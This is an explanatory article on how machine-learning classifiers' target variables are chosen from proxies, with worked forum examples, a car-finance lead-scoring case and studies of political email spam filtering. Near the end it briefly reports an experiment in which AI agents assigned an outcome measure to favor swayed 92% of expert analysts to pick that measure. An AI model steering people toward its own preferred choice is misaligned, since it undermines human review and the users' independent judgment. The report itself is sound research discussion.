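# How the target variable of a classifier is chosen, and what the system enforces as a result

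## What a target variable is and how a classifier learns it

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. Email services use classifiers to pick out spam, websites to find abusive comments, and hospitals to find patients who may need extra care. Some employers use them to rank job applicants. Most classifiers are now built with machine learning. Developers collect past cases in which somebody has already recorded an answer, and a training program searches for a rule that reproduces those answers, so nobody writes the rule by hand. The recorded answer is the classifier's target variable. It might be a spam label, an essay grade or a new arrest.

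Choosing a target variable is hard because databases seldom record what people care about, such as whether a comment is abusive or how sick a patient is. They usually record something related, such as a complaint, a bill, or a manager's rating. Developers train the classifier on what is recorded, and the finished system applies their choice of target to every message or person it handles.

### Learning from labeled examples

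Engineers call this kind of training supervised learning. Each example has features, written X, which are the facts the program can use about a case, and a label, written Y, which is the value of the target variable for that case. For an email, the features might be its words and the sender's address, and the label is 1 for spam and 0 for anything else. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes how a spam filter is trained. People mark messages as spam or not spam, and the computer finds the characteristics that are associated with the spam mark, such as a phrase about a magic weight loss pill or a certain network address.

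Much of how a classifier learns is counting. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine learning textbook, Hardt and Recht (2021) start by predicting the sex of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from the number of rings on the shell. For each number of rings, they count the males and females and predict whichever sex is more common. The resulting rule predicts "male" for up to eight rings and "female" for nine or more. No other rule that uses only the rings makes fewer mistakes on that population, but this one still makes many because the counts of males and females are close.

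Counting breaks down when each example has thousands of features, since hardly any two emails are alike. So developers pick a family of formulas with adjustable numbers and a loss function, which measures how far a formula's output is from the label. The training program adjusts the numbers to reduce the total loss. With the usual loss functions, the output that minimizes the average loss is a probability. Suppose 30% of a group of comments with identical features carry the label 1, and the loss is the square of the gap between score and label. Giving them all the score s produces an average loss of 0.3(1 − s)² + 0.7s², which is smallest at s = 0.3. The model's score therefore approximates P(Y = 1 | X), the share of cases with these features that carry the label 1. If the approximation is good, the scores are calibrated, meaning that among cases with a score of 10%, about 10% carry the label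 1.

A score leads to action only once somebody sets a threshold, the cut-off above which the system acts. The best threshold depends on how bad it is to flag a case wrongly (a false positive) and to miss one wrongly (a false negative). Hardt and Recht derive that, if correct decisions do no harm, the system should act when P(Y = 1 | X) divided by P(Y = 0 | X) is at least the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If deleting a harmless comment is four times as bad as leaving a harmful one up, the threshold is 80%.

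### From construct to action

For example, the owner of an online forum wants to remove abusive comments and has written rules that define abuse. Abusiveness is a construct, something people care about but usually cannot observe directly. The forum logs which comments users report, so its developers use reports as a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct. The later steps start from this proxy and end with the forum deleting a comment.

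| Step | On the forum | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Abusiveness, as the written rules describe it | Owners, managers, clients or lawmakers |
| Proxy | Whether any user reported the comment | Data scientists, from the data they can get |
| Label | 1 for a reported comment, 0 for any other | Users who press the button; elsewhere annotators (people asked to assign labels), clerks or doctors |
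| Score | Estimated probability of a report | The training program, with formulas and a loss function that data scientists chose |
| Threshold | 50% | Data scientists, often with people who know the field |
| Action | Delete the comment | The organization that runs the system |

The system enforces the rule that results from the label, the threshold and the action together. On this forum, that rule is "delete any comment whose features make a report more likely than not". The forum's published rules may be quite different, and they affect the classifier only if they shaped the labels. Lowering the threshold to 20% would make the enforced rule much stricter without retraining. Sending comments to a moderator instead of deleting them would make it milder.

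The right-hand column simplifies how targets are chosen. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had arrived at their targets. They mostly started from existing data, tried a target, looked at the results and changed it. Few had started from a definition and then gathered data to fit it. They weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, the resources a target would need, and whether its definition would also work at another hospital or school. Inside a company, the choice may also go through rounds of negotiation.

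Of these criteria, validity was flexible, but several participants had strict minimums for predictive performance. One would go ahead with a project only if the model reached an AU-ROC of 0.7. AU-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Another participant, who wanted to predict the complications of diabetes, started with a cardiovascular outcome but found it hard to predict. The participant switched to a measure of kidney function, which was closely related to the biomarkers already in the data. The project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and the participant would have worried more about the switch in a clinical setting. Still, it shows how requiring good test scores can lead people to choose a target because it is easy to predict.

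People outside the data team also influence the choice. A participant who worked on animal health went through 20 to 30 rounds with a vet to decide what should count as a given disease in the records, and accepted that about 10% of the labels would stay wrong. Clinicians may help choose the cut-off above which a patient gets a place in a program. These findings come from 15 people whom the researchers found through their own professional networks, so they are good evidence of how such choices happen but weak evidence of how often. They also cover only people who build models. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that an organization may deploy a classifier for which other people have already made many of the important choices.

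### Where the idea comes from

Lawyers and social scientists came to this problem separately. On the legal side the usual starting point is Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an essay that the *California Law Review* published in 2016. They wanted to know how data mining could put protected groups at a disadvantage when nobody intended it. Zuiderveen Borgesius counts five routes in their essay: the definition of the target variable and its categories, the labeling of the training examples, the way those examples were collected, the choice of features, and proxies. (By "proxy" Barocas and Selbst mean a feature that correlates with membership in a protected group, which is different from a quantity that stands in for a construct.)

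Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, that an employer who wants "good" employees has to turn that wish into a question about a specific, measurable property before a computer can use it. Reasonable people will disagree about which property to use. The computer cannot correct that choice, because it "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth". Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If poorer people live farther from work and get stuck in traffic more often, the definition counts against them, even when they do the job better than their colleagues and the attendance records are accurate.

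Social scientists had faced this problem for much longer because they routinely study constructs that nobody can observe, such as intelligence, political ideology and socioeconomic status. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their methods to computer science. A measurement model links a construct to data that somebody can collect. The simplest model of socioeconomic status sets it equal to income, which places an artist with a large fortune and a small income too low. A developer who trains on a proxy also adopts a measurement model, explicitly or implicitly.

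Measurements lack reliability if they change when the thing being measured has not. Jacobs and Wallach cite a statistical model of teacher effectiveness that scored a New York City teacher with over 26 years' experience at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Measurements can also lack construct validity, which is the degree to which a proxy measures the construct it stands for rather than something else.

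Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, each of which can be put as a question about the forum's reports. Do the reported comments look abusive at a glance (face validity)? Do the reports cover every kind of abuse in the rules, and nothing else (content validity)? Do they match a measure that people already have reason to trust, such as the rulings of experienced moderators (convergent validity)? Do they reflect something they should not, such as how unpopular an opinion is (discriminant validity)? Do they help to predict related facts, such as which users moderators later ban (predictive validity)? Do they support what researchers have reason to believe about abuse (hypothesis validity)? What happens once the forum acts on them (consequential validity)? For example, users who notice that a report gets a comment deleted may start reporting people they disagree with.

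### The forum in numbers

Suppose the forum has 1,000 comments. Users reported 60 of them, 40 broke the written rules, and 25 did both.

| | Broke the rules | Kept to the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Not reported | 15 | 925 | 940 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Suppose the developers build a model that predicts reports perfectly. They test it in the standard way, by comparing its output with the labels on comments they kept out of training, and it scores 100% accuracy.

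Measured against the written rules, the same model deletes 35 comments that follow the rules and misses 15 that break them. Its accuracy, the share of comments it handles correctly, is (25 + 925) / 1,000, or 95%. Its precision, the share of deleted comments that broke the rules, is 25/60, or about 42%. Its recall, the share of rule-breaking comments it caught, is 25/40, or 62.5%. The 95% accuracy overstates how well the model works, because only 40 of the 1,000 comments break the rules, so a program that deleted nothing would be 96% accurate.

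The test did not reveal this because the test comments came from the same log as the training comments. Their labels record whether a user pressed the button. No column records whether a comment broke the rules, so no calculation on the table can show how far the two differ. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the outcome people care about and Y for the proxy in the data, and divides the developers' work into two steps. In the measurement step, developers choose something observable to represent Y*. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that proxy. Held-out data can show how well the prediction step went but not the measurement step, because Y* is missing from that data too. Some researchers skip the measurement step without saying so. Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods for combining human and machine judgment that treat Y and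 Y* as the same thing.

Test scores can also steer developers to the wrong model. Here are four programs the forum might consider, with their accuracy by each standard.

| Program | Accuracy on the test (reports) | Accuracy by the written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes exactly the reported comments | 100% | 95% |
| Deletes only the 25 comments that were both | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| Deletes exactly the rule-breaking comments | 95% | 100% |
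| Deletes nothing | 94% | 96% |

A developer who picks the program with the highest test score gets the one with the lowest accuracy under the rules. The program that follows the rules exactly ranks only third on the test. The developer can't estimate accuracy under the rules from a test score without knowing how often the labels and rules disagree. They disagree on 5% of these comments, so a model with a 2% error rate on the test could have an error rate from 3% to 7% under the rules.

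The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues credit to Chouldechova and colleagues, can help find this sort of problem before anyone builds a system. It involves imagining a model that predicts the proxy with perfect accuracy and listing the worries that remain. The forum example is an Oracle Test in which 50 comments get the wrong treatment even though prediction is perfect.

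The written rules may not be the right standard. If the owner wants the community to police itself, reports are what matter, and the 35 "innocent" comments are not mistakes. The rules are also only an attempt to define abusiveness, and two moderators may read them differently. A false positive therefore has to be defined relative to a particular label. The test is still inadequate, because it gives 100% whichever standard the owner has in mind. In discussing rival definitions of fairness, Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes about how to measure something everyone understands in the same way from disputes about what the thing is. They regard the second kind as disputes about values, and want people to conduct them openly rather than hide them in the mathematics.

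### Why more data does not help

If the forum collected a million comments with the same proportions, its model would delete 35,000 acceptable comments and miss 15,000 that should be deleted. Extra examples bring the score closer to P(Y = 1 | X), but Y still records only whether someone reported the comment.

Jacobs and Wallach use a person's height to explain when repeated measurement helps. Each measurement is the true height plus an error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. But if the ruler is missing its first two centimeters, every reading is two centimeters too high, and so is the average of a million readings. Errors may also differ between groups of people. They cite a study of dating websites by Toma and colleagues, in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. Averaging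 the heights in those profiles would overstate men's average height by more than women's, however many profiles there were.

Suppose the forum stops using reports as labels and has moderators label all 1,000 comments by the written rules, and they mislabel a random 5%. That makes about 50 wrong labels, the same number as before, but they do much less damage. If p is the true probability that a comment with certain features breaks the rules, the probability that it is labeled as breaking them is 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p. This is above 50% exactly when p is above 50%, so given enough examples, a model trained on these labels will delete the same comments as one trained on perfect labels. Testing against the faulty labels would understate the model's accuracy, since even a model that followed the rules perfectly would score only about 95%.

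The 50 disagreements between reports and rules don't cancel out like this if they follow a pattern. Perhaps most of the 35 innocent comments voiced unpopular opinions, and most of the 15 missed ones appeared in threads where the readers enjoyed the abuse. The disagreements can then be predicted from the features, and the model will learn them. This is target variable bias, a systematic difference between the outcome that decision-makers care about and the outcome recorded as the label. Real labels usually contain both random and systematic errors, and more data will average out only the random ones. Tired moderators, for example, make some mistakes at random but also misjudge sarcasm more often than slurs.

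Guerdan and colleagues took the term from earlier work and use it for five sources of bias. One of them, a proxy that mismeasures the construct, can affect any classifier. The other four arise when the decision itself affects the outcome or determines whether anyone observes it. For instance, a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Missing outcomes like this are especially problematic when the labels record an agency's own actions.

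Detecting any of this requires information from outside the training labels. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one proxy and then checking it against other outcomes that experts consider reasonable stand-ins for the same construct. Those outcomes need to be independent of the proxy's flaws. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing against measures that haven't been properly validated can give a false sense of security. For example, the forum's downvotes would probably correlate well with its reports because both come from the same readers.

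A better check would be for moderators to judge some comments by the written rules. Reading the 60 comments the model flags is quick and shows that its precision is 42%. Finding the violations it misses takes longer, because only 15 of the other 940 comments broke the rules. A random sample of 300 of those would include about five.

In real projects, measuring the quantity of interest directly can be impractical. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who worked on an online mathematics tutor and needed to know which students were weak readers. Good reading tests existed, but only a small fraction of schools shared their scores, and the data scientist did not want to take more class time for testing. The team instead used students' performance on an early lesson in the software as a stand-in for reading ability, and checked it against scores from the few schools that shared them.

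## A car-finance firm decides what a good sales lead is

Researchers rarely get to watch a company choose a target variable. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a project in which the target changed several times before the work stopped. One of the two researchers spent six months of 2017 working on projects as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company, and recorded more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. The paper uses pseudonyms for the company and its staff.

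The project took place at CarCorp, a subsidiary that sold car dealers leads, which are information about possible customers. These were people who wanted a car loan but had little credit history or a low credit score, between 300 and 600 on a scale that runs to 850. They entered their details online, and dealers paid CarCorp for their names, addresses, and mortgage and job details.

### From lead quality to a credit score

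CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted, but they all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business. The business team eventually narrowed this down to whether a lead was "financeable", meaning how likely the person was to buy a car, or to get a loan for one, once a dealer had the lead.

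Dealers approve loans by different rules, so one dealer might finance a person another would turn down. The teams therefore defined a good lead for a dealer as one that dealer could finance. They planned to match each lead with the dealer most likely to approve the loan.

To train such a model, they needed records of dealers' past decisions. Few dealers shared these with CarCorp because they had little to gain. The data scientists said matching was impossible without more of this data and told the business team to invest in collecting it. In the meantime, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

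Credit scores were an obvious candidate because dealers rely on them heavily. A business analyst, called Ron in the study, described two people with the same age, income and housing payment but very different credit scores. CarCorp could hardly tell them apart, but a dealer might finance only one of them. Dealers get exact scores from credit bureaus when someone applies for a loan. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, CarCorp could not get these scores without the person's consent, and people had no reason to consent when the company made no lending decisions. CarCorp had only approximate score ranges, supplied by business partners, for about 100,000 leads (10% of the total).

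Analysts did improve CarCorp's predictions of who could get a loan by using these ranges as a feature. The business team wondered whether machine learning could predict the ranges for the other 90% of leads, which would turn the credit score from a feature into the target.

But the ranges overlapped. One partner might use 476–525 and 526–575 while another used 451–500 and 501–550, so a person with a score of 490 would be in a different category depending on who sent the lead. A data scientist called Alex began reconciling the ranges. Then the business analysts suggested using a single cutoff of 500 as a shortcut. According to market research and word of mouth in the trade, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of a loan. The target became whether a lead's credit score was above 500, so Alex no longer had to reconcile ranges such as 376–425 and 401–450, which were both below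 the cutoff.

Passi and Barocas call the result a "chain of proxies". The credit score stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for whether a lead was financeable, which stood in for the lead's quality. Each substitution can introduce errors. If each gave the wrong answer for 10% of leads, independently of the others, the credit score would agree with lead quality only when all three were right or when two errors cancelled out. That would happen for 0.9³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or about 76% of leads, so even a model that predicted credit scores perfectly would misjudge the other 24%.

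### Why the 476–525 range defeated the model

Under the new target, everyone in the 451–500 range belongs in the lower group. The 476–525 range contains 25 whole-number scores up to 500 and 25 above it. If people are spread evenly across that range, giving them all the same label is wrong for half of them. Many of CarCorp's leads fell in this range. Alex tried several ways to separate them, but the best accuracy was only slightly better than a coin flip.

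Exact scores might not have solved the problem. Somebody who scores 495 probably looks much like somebody who scores 505 in the other data, and Alex thought CarCorp had too few features to tell such people apart. Mistakes near the cut-off were also serious, because people just above it were the ones CarCorp most wanted to find.

The team looked for more data. Free tax statistics for each zip code, such as income and house affordability, did not help. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but Alex could not tell without buying it whether it would improve the model, and the description on Experian's website was unconvincing. The team decided against buying it. Two months later the project stopped for lack of progress.

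Alex blamed the data. Ron thought the business team had expected "magic" and that the problem was too hard. People came to CarCorp because they had already struggled to get a loan. In Ron's view, people with good credit are much alike, since they pay their bills on time and have a steady income, but bad credit has thousands of causes, such as gambling, divorce or unstable work in the past. Few of these show up in the data. Ron believed a model could tell a score of 750 from one of 450, but CarCorp had to distinguish between different kinds of low score.

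Ron's explanation of why credit scores were hard to predict is plausible, but CarCorp had set out to do a different task, which was to send dealers better leads. The plan to match leads with dealers never got a proper trial because the data for it was missing, so the project did not show that better leads were impossible.

### How other data scientists adjust their targets

Passi and Barocas saw similar changes in other projects at the same company, though they chose CarCorp because the changes were especially visible there. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists who worked in much the same way, which they call bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is at hand.

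The data scientists judged their targets by five criteria:

- **Validity** is whether the target measures what people care about. One participant doubted that a long hospital stay showed how sick someone was, because 12 hours in an emergency department could also be due to crowding or a shortage of staff.
- **Predictive performance** is how well a model can predict the target. Some participants set a minimum score for this.
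- **Resource requirements** are what the target costs to collect and maintain. The developer of the mathematics tutor ruled out extra reading tests for this reason.
- **Portability** is whether the definition works elsewhere. A participant in animal health used coarse health information so that the model could run at different clinics.
- **Simplicity** is how easy the target is to explain and maintain. One participant combined several measures of student engagement, but colleagues distrusted the result when it contradicted their beliefs about new product features.

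CarCorp's first target failed on resources, since the firm could not get enough dealers' decisions. Its last target failed on predictive performance.

Guerdan and colleagues identify five strategies data scientists can use to change a target that falls short, and they classify CarCorp's change as swapping.

| Strategy | What it involves | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reusing a target from a similar project | Predicting whether university applicants will get a college grade average above 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so |
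| Composing | Combining several outcomes into one target | Measuring "academic work ethic" from school grades and test scores together |
| Swapping | Replacing the target with another outcome | Moving from heart disease to kidney function as the complication of diabetes to predict |
| Bridging | Using a cheap measure and checking it against a trusted one | Judging reading ability from an early mathematics lesson, then comparing the results with reading tests from a few schools |
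| Refining | Making small changes to the definition of a label | Adding a rule about white blood cell counts after a vet found animals with the wrong diagnosis |

The participant devised the work-ethic measure by building a model that predicted students' grades from their test scores, then treating the gap between actual and predicted grades as work ethic. A student with a predicted grade average of 3.6 and an actual average of 3.1 scored −0.5, which suggested poor work ethic. While teaching first-year students, the participant noticed that those with low scores were more willing to copy homework. The measure also matched later records of who stayed and graduated. That is some evidence for the measure, but illness or a paid job could lower a student's grades and make graduation less likely without any lack of effort.

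Participants were more flexible about validity than about predictive performance, especially when they thought little was at stake. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because performance is easy to reduce to one number, while validity requires several kinds of evidence. Similarly, the teams at CarCorp carried on when credit scores replaced dealers' decisions, but the project stopped when the model could not predict the new target.

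One participant did abandon a project over validity. The model was meant to flag patients at risk of celiac disease in a general clinic, and it predicted test results accurately. But doctors had ordered those tests for people who already looked sick, so the model's accuracy was weak evidence of how it would do with everyone else. The participant could not solve this problem, and learned only after the project ended that biostatisticians had methods for such data.

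### When the ethical choice is made

If a target causes people to be treated badly, the fault may lie in the original goal or in later changes. Passi and Barocas use the example of financial-aid leveraging, in which US universities predict how large a discount will persuade each applicant to enroll. The writer Matthew Quirk describes how a university can split a $20,000 scholarship, enough to cover a poor student's tuition, into four $5,000 scholarships for wealthier students. Each pays the remaining $15,000 a year, so the university earns $240,000 over four years.

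Jack Cook, who considered a similar case of university recruitment in an encyclopedia entry on the ethics of data mining, thought the process was wrong from the beginning. He reasoned that a university that had asked for the most diverse class with a certain graduation rate would have got different results. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had also argued that people should examine a system's original purpose separately from any bias that enters during development. Peter Danielson gave the technology a larger role, arguing that it encourages universities to recruit this way. Passi and Barocas object that these accounts leave out the work between the goal and the finished model, when a university decides what counts as a good student and how to weigh quality against cost and diversity.

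CarCorp's original goal was to keep dealers paying, so every version of the target measured what a borrower was worth to a dealer. None measured whether the borrower could afford the loan or would get a fair interest rate. A reviewer could have pointed out this omission on the first day.

But the goal did not determine which borrowers would reach a dealer. If a person with a credit score of 480 resembled people that one dealer had often financed, the matching model would send them to that dealer, while the credit-score model would discard the lead. If dealers had tended to reject a group out of prejudice, the matching model would learn from those rejections and might rank a member of that group with a score of 520 low for every dealer, while the credit-score model would pass the lead on.

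Passi and Barocas conclude that matching looks better if the priority is to give people more chances of a loan, and that the credit-score target may be better if the priority is to counter dealers' biases. They do not say which priority matters more. The case for credit scores depends on the scores being less biased than the dealers.

Both targets served the same goal, so the choice between these two borrowers depended only on the later adjustments. Staff made those adjustments because records were missing and ranges overlapped, and they did not explicitly debate the system's ethics. A review of the project's goals at the start would have missed the exclusion of everyone below 500, because nobody had proposed that rule yet. The project stopped without a usable model, so the amount of harm either target would have done is unknown.

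### The case for improvised targets

Guerdan and colleagues think that making data scientists settle on a target before they train a predictive model would be the wrong remedy, and compare it to "blindfolding the bricoleur". Social scientists do something similar when they preregister a study by recording their hypotheses and outcome measures before they run the analysis. But data scientists usually have to work with existing data, and they may discover a problem only when they see a model's output, as one developer did when an essay-scoring model almost never gave the top mark. The researchers also cite city planning, where rigid renewal projects often destroyed neighborhoods that worked, and software development, where teams replaced detailed advance plans with methods that let them adapt.

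They argue that scarcity can also lead to good ideas. The developer of the mathematics tutor came up with the substitute for reading tests because the team had so few test scores. But the developer said the team would have collected the scores if it had had unlimited access to data, so the substitute was a good second choice. Most of the evidence for improvised targets comes from the people who built them, and the study did not interview the students and patients whom the models assessed.

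Guerdan and colleagues found signs of what they call standard erosion, in which a team lowers its standard for validity a little with each change of target. To limit this, they suggest that teams set a minimum for every criterion before they begin. At CarCorp, the teams could have used the few dealers who shared their decisions to count how often people with scores below 500 were financed, and decided beforehand how many such borrowers they were willing to lose. Setting a minimum is harder when no trusted outcome is available for comparison, and the researchers leave better measures of validity to future work.

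### When a language model picks the target

Data scientists now also use language models to build predictive models, and may let the language model choose the target. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on one part of this choice. Suppose an employment service wants to offer job training to the people who would earn least without it. Some people in its records have already had the training, which may have raised their earnings. A model fitted to everyone's earnings therefore predicts what people earn under the service's past enrollment decisions, but the service needs to know what they would earn without training. One solution is to fit the model only to people who did not enroll. This works if, among people with the same features, enrollment was unrelated to what they would have earned without training.

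Zhang and Coston gave the language models tasks of this kind in employment, healthcare and child welfare, and checked whether the models' code estimated the right quantity. Without a hint in the prompt, the six older models estimated it in 20% of responses about employment and in none about healthcare or child welfare. Five models that were new in September 2026 did so in 78% of responses about employment, 23% about child welfare and 2% about healthcare. Zhang and Coston suspect the models did best on employment because the data came from a well-known study, which the models may have seen in training.

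The newer models got 448 of 450 responses right when the prompt explained in ordinary language how the intervention affects outcomes and how people would use the predictions. Without that explanation, they did much worse, and often mentioned the problem but did not fix it. This happened in 86 of their 150 child-welfare responses, though they warned in 63 of those 86 that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention.

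Zhang and Coston tested a problem with a known technical solution and did not test choices between proxies. No technical procedure can settle whether CarCorp should have used dealers' decisions or credit scores. Human review may not be much of a safeguard for such choices. In an Anthropic experiment that Zhang and Coston cite, researchers randomly assigned each AI agent an outcome measure to favor, and 92% of the expert analysts working with the agents chose the measure assigned to their agent.

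## Spam: mail the recipient does not want, or mail nobody asked for

CarCorp's staff had to search for a target, but an email service gets one from its users, who label a message every time they press the "report spam" button. People mostly agree that ads for miracle pills are spam, but they disagree about newsletters, sales offers and politicians' appeals for money. The label is therefore less settled than its frequent use as a first example in machine learning courses suggests. In the United States, arguments over political email have led to a lawsuit, a letter from a federal regulator and two special programs at Gmail.

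### Three definitions of spam

One definition of spam depends on how the sender behaves. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the definition from Cormack and Lynam, who built a collection of emails for testing filters, as unsolicited or unwanted email that a sender distributes indiscriminately and that has no current relation to the recipient. The paper contrasts this with Google's definition, under which spam is anything the user does not want. Companies that keep blocklists of spammers instead check whether a sender's mail reaches spam traps, which are addresses that no real person uses.

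To label emails by Cormack and Lynam's definition, an annotator would have to find out whether the recipient signed up and how the sender chose the addresses. The text of an email rarely shows either. A filter trained on such labels would enforce a rule about consent, and would let through all the unwanted mail a company sends to people who once agreed to receive its newsletter.

Google's definition is easier to apply because recipients provide the labels. Unlike the annotators who rate strangers' comments for toxicity filters, recipients judge mail in their own inbox. They can report a message without giving a reason, even if they once signed up for it. Google's FAQ for bulk senders warns that reports make a sender's later messages more likely to land in spam. The enforced rule is roughly "do not send people what people like them report". The labels are least reliable for messages that nobody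 reports, because some of those are welcome and others go straight into the trash.

Spam traps are email addresses that operators set up to record who writes to them, so nobody has to judge any message. A sender who reaches many traps has probably copied addresses from websites or bought a list, according to Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about computer crime. The label applies to the sender's domain (the part of an email address after the @), and email services receive it through blocklists. A filter that uses such a blocklist enforces good mailing-list practices on all mail that comes from the domain or links to it.

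The three definitions agree about pills but not about more ordinary mail:

| Email | Unsolicited and indiscriminate | Unwanted by the user | Reaches spam traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill advertisement, sent to addresses copied from websites | Spam | Spam | Spam |
| Shop newsletter that the recipient signed up for and is now tired of | Not spam | Spam | Not spam, if everyone on the list signed up |
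| Campaign appeal sent to a bought list, received by someone who is glad to get it | Spam | Not spam | Spam, if the list contains traps |

The same text can therefore pass or fail depending on the mailing list. Suppose a campaign sends one appeal to two lists of 100,000 addresses each. The first list holds people who signed up on the campaign's website, and 100 of them report the email as spam. The campaign bought the second list, and 600 people on it report the email. A filter that uses only the text must give every copy the same score. Its best estimate of the chance that a recipient will report the email is the overall report rate, 700 out of 200,000, or 0.35%.

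If the campaign uses a different domain for each list and the filter takes the domain into account, the estimates become 0.1% and 0.6%. With a cut-off at 0.3%, the appeal reaches the inboxes of people who signed up and goes to spam for everyone else. But if the campaign uses one domain for both lists, the people who did not sign up raise the domain's rate to 0.35%, and the appeal goes to spam for everyone.

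### The 2020 election study

Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University tested whether spam filters treated the two main US parties alike. They created 102 email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for emails from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. The accounts received 318,108 emails between July 1 and November 30, 2020. The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched, so the filters had no user reactions to learn from in those accounts.

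In the untouched accounts, Gmail marked 67.6% of right-wing campaign emails as spam and 8.2% of left-wing ones. Outlook marked 95.8% of left-wing emails and 75.4% of right-wing ones. Yahoo also marked a larger share of left-wing emails, by 14.2 percentage points.

How many of these decisions were mistakes depends on the definition of spam. The researchers had signed up for the mail, so if spam means unsolicited mail, nearly everything in the spam folders was a false positive, and Outlook did worst for both parties. If spam means mail the user does not want, the mistakes can't be counted, because the accounts had no real users with preferences. Gmail had to rely on other information, probably including how real users had reacted to similar mail.

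To check whether differences between the parties' emails explained the gap in filtering, the researchers used propensity score matching, which pairs similar cases from two groups. They estimated from each email's features the probability that it came from the party whose mail the service filtered more, then paired emails from opposite parties that had nearly equal probabilities. One analysis used features such as the number of words, links and capital letters, and six others used words typical of certain topics. On Gmail, the gap between the parties stayed above 40 percentage points in every matched comparison.

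Iqbal and colleagues conclude that a sender's political affiliation appears to play some role. The matching makes it unlikely that wording or layout explains the gap, but features they did not match could still explain it. The most important of these is the sender's history, meaning how often people had reported its domain and how many spam traps it had hit. They considered matching on the server that sent each email but decided against it because most mail from both parties went through a few large marketing companies. Campaigns that used the same company could still differ in their own domains.

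Gmail also marked a larger share of each party's mail as spam in weeks when that party sent more, with a correlation of about 0.45 for both parties. This is consistent with sending habits explaining the difference, but does not prove it. The study provides strong evidence that the filters treated the parties differently, but only weak evidence about why.

### What happened when users reacted

In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 other accounts on each service to test three behaviors, with four accounts for each. Reading every email made almost no difference on any service. Moving everything in the inbox to the spam folder every five days brought Gmail's spam rate to 54.2% for left-wing mail and 83.9% for right-wing mail.

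The opposite action, moving everything from spam to the inbox, had a larger effect. After five rounds, Gmail marked 5.34% of right-wing emails as spam and no left-wing ones. Outlook's spam rate fell by only 5 percentage points for left-wing mail and 8.3 for right-wing mail, and Yahoo's changes were also slight.

Each group had only four accounts, though the filters had treated the untouched accounts very consistently. The results suggest that Gmail does try to predict what each user wants, as its definition implies, and that the gap between the parties mostly reflected its default treatment of users who had expressed no preference. That default still matters because, as Iqbal and colleagues point out, people seldom open their spam folders, so an undecided voter is unlikely to correct the filter.

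The researchers also suggest that the filters may have learned from voters who reported certain campaign emails, and write that they have "no reason to believe that there were deliberate attempts" to influence voters. The Republican National Committee (RNC) and two other party committees nevertheless cited the study at length in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that Google was in effect helping Democrats. In the complaint, they answered the question of whether the services showed political bias with "a resounding 'yes'".

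That described the percentages fairly, but the paper did not support a charge of intentional bias. Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, also objected that Republicans had focused on Gmail and ignored the services that caught more Democratic mail. The FEC dismissed the complaint.

### Asking recipients directly

On September 13, 2022, with the FEC's approval, Google began a pilot that let campaign emails from registered senders skip ordinary spam detection and left the decision to recipients. The first message from each sender came with a prompt that asked whether the user wanted more. According to an FEC memo quoted in Android Central's *Gmail starts pilot program to exempt political emails from spam filter*, users who did not opt out kept getting the mail, but could opt out at any time by marking a message as spam. More than 100 committees from both parties joined before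 the pilot ended on January 31, 2023.

The pilot kept Google's definition of spam, but Gmail now asked users whether they wanted a campaign's mail instead of predicting it from other people's behavior. This removed one source of false positives, but Gmail counted no answer as a yes, and a person on 100 campaigns' lists would have had to reject each sender separately.

The RNC sued Google later that year, claiming that Gmail had sent its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. Google replied that the party had not signed up for the pilot. Daniel Calabretta, the district judge, dismissed the case and called the claims "pure speculation". The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* on January 16, 2026. The three judges ruled on whether the RNC had a valid legal claim and made no finding about whether the filter was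 biased.

The judges described spam filtering as a service that Google provides to its users, and much of their ruling depended on the RNC not being a Gmail user. For that reason, it lacked the "special relationship" that two of its claims required, and it could not sue under California's law against discrimination by businesses. It could not get an injunction either, because by its own account the problem had stopped in October 2022. The judges added that a duty of care toward senders might discourage useful spam filtering. On this reasoning, a sender who disagrees with a spam label has few grounds to sue, though the decision sets no precedent.

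### WinRed and the spam traps

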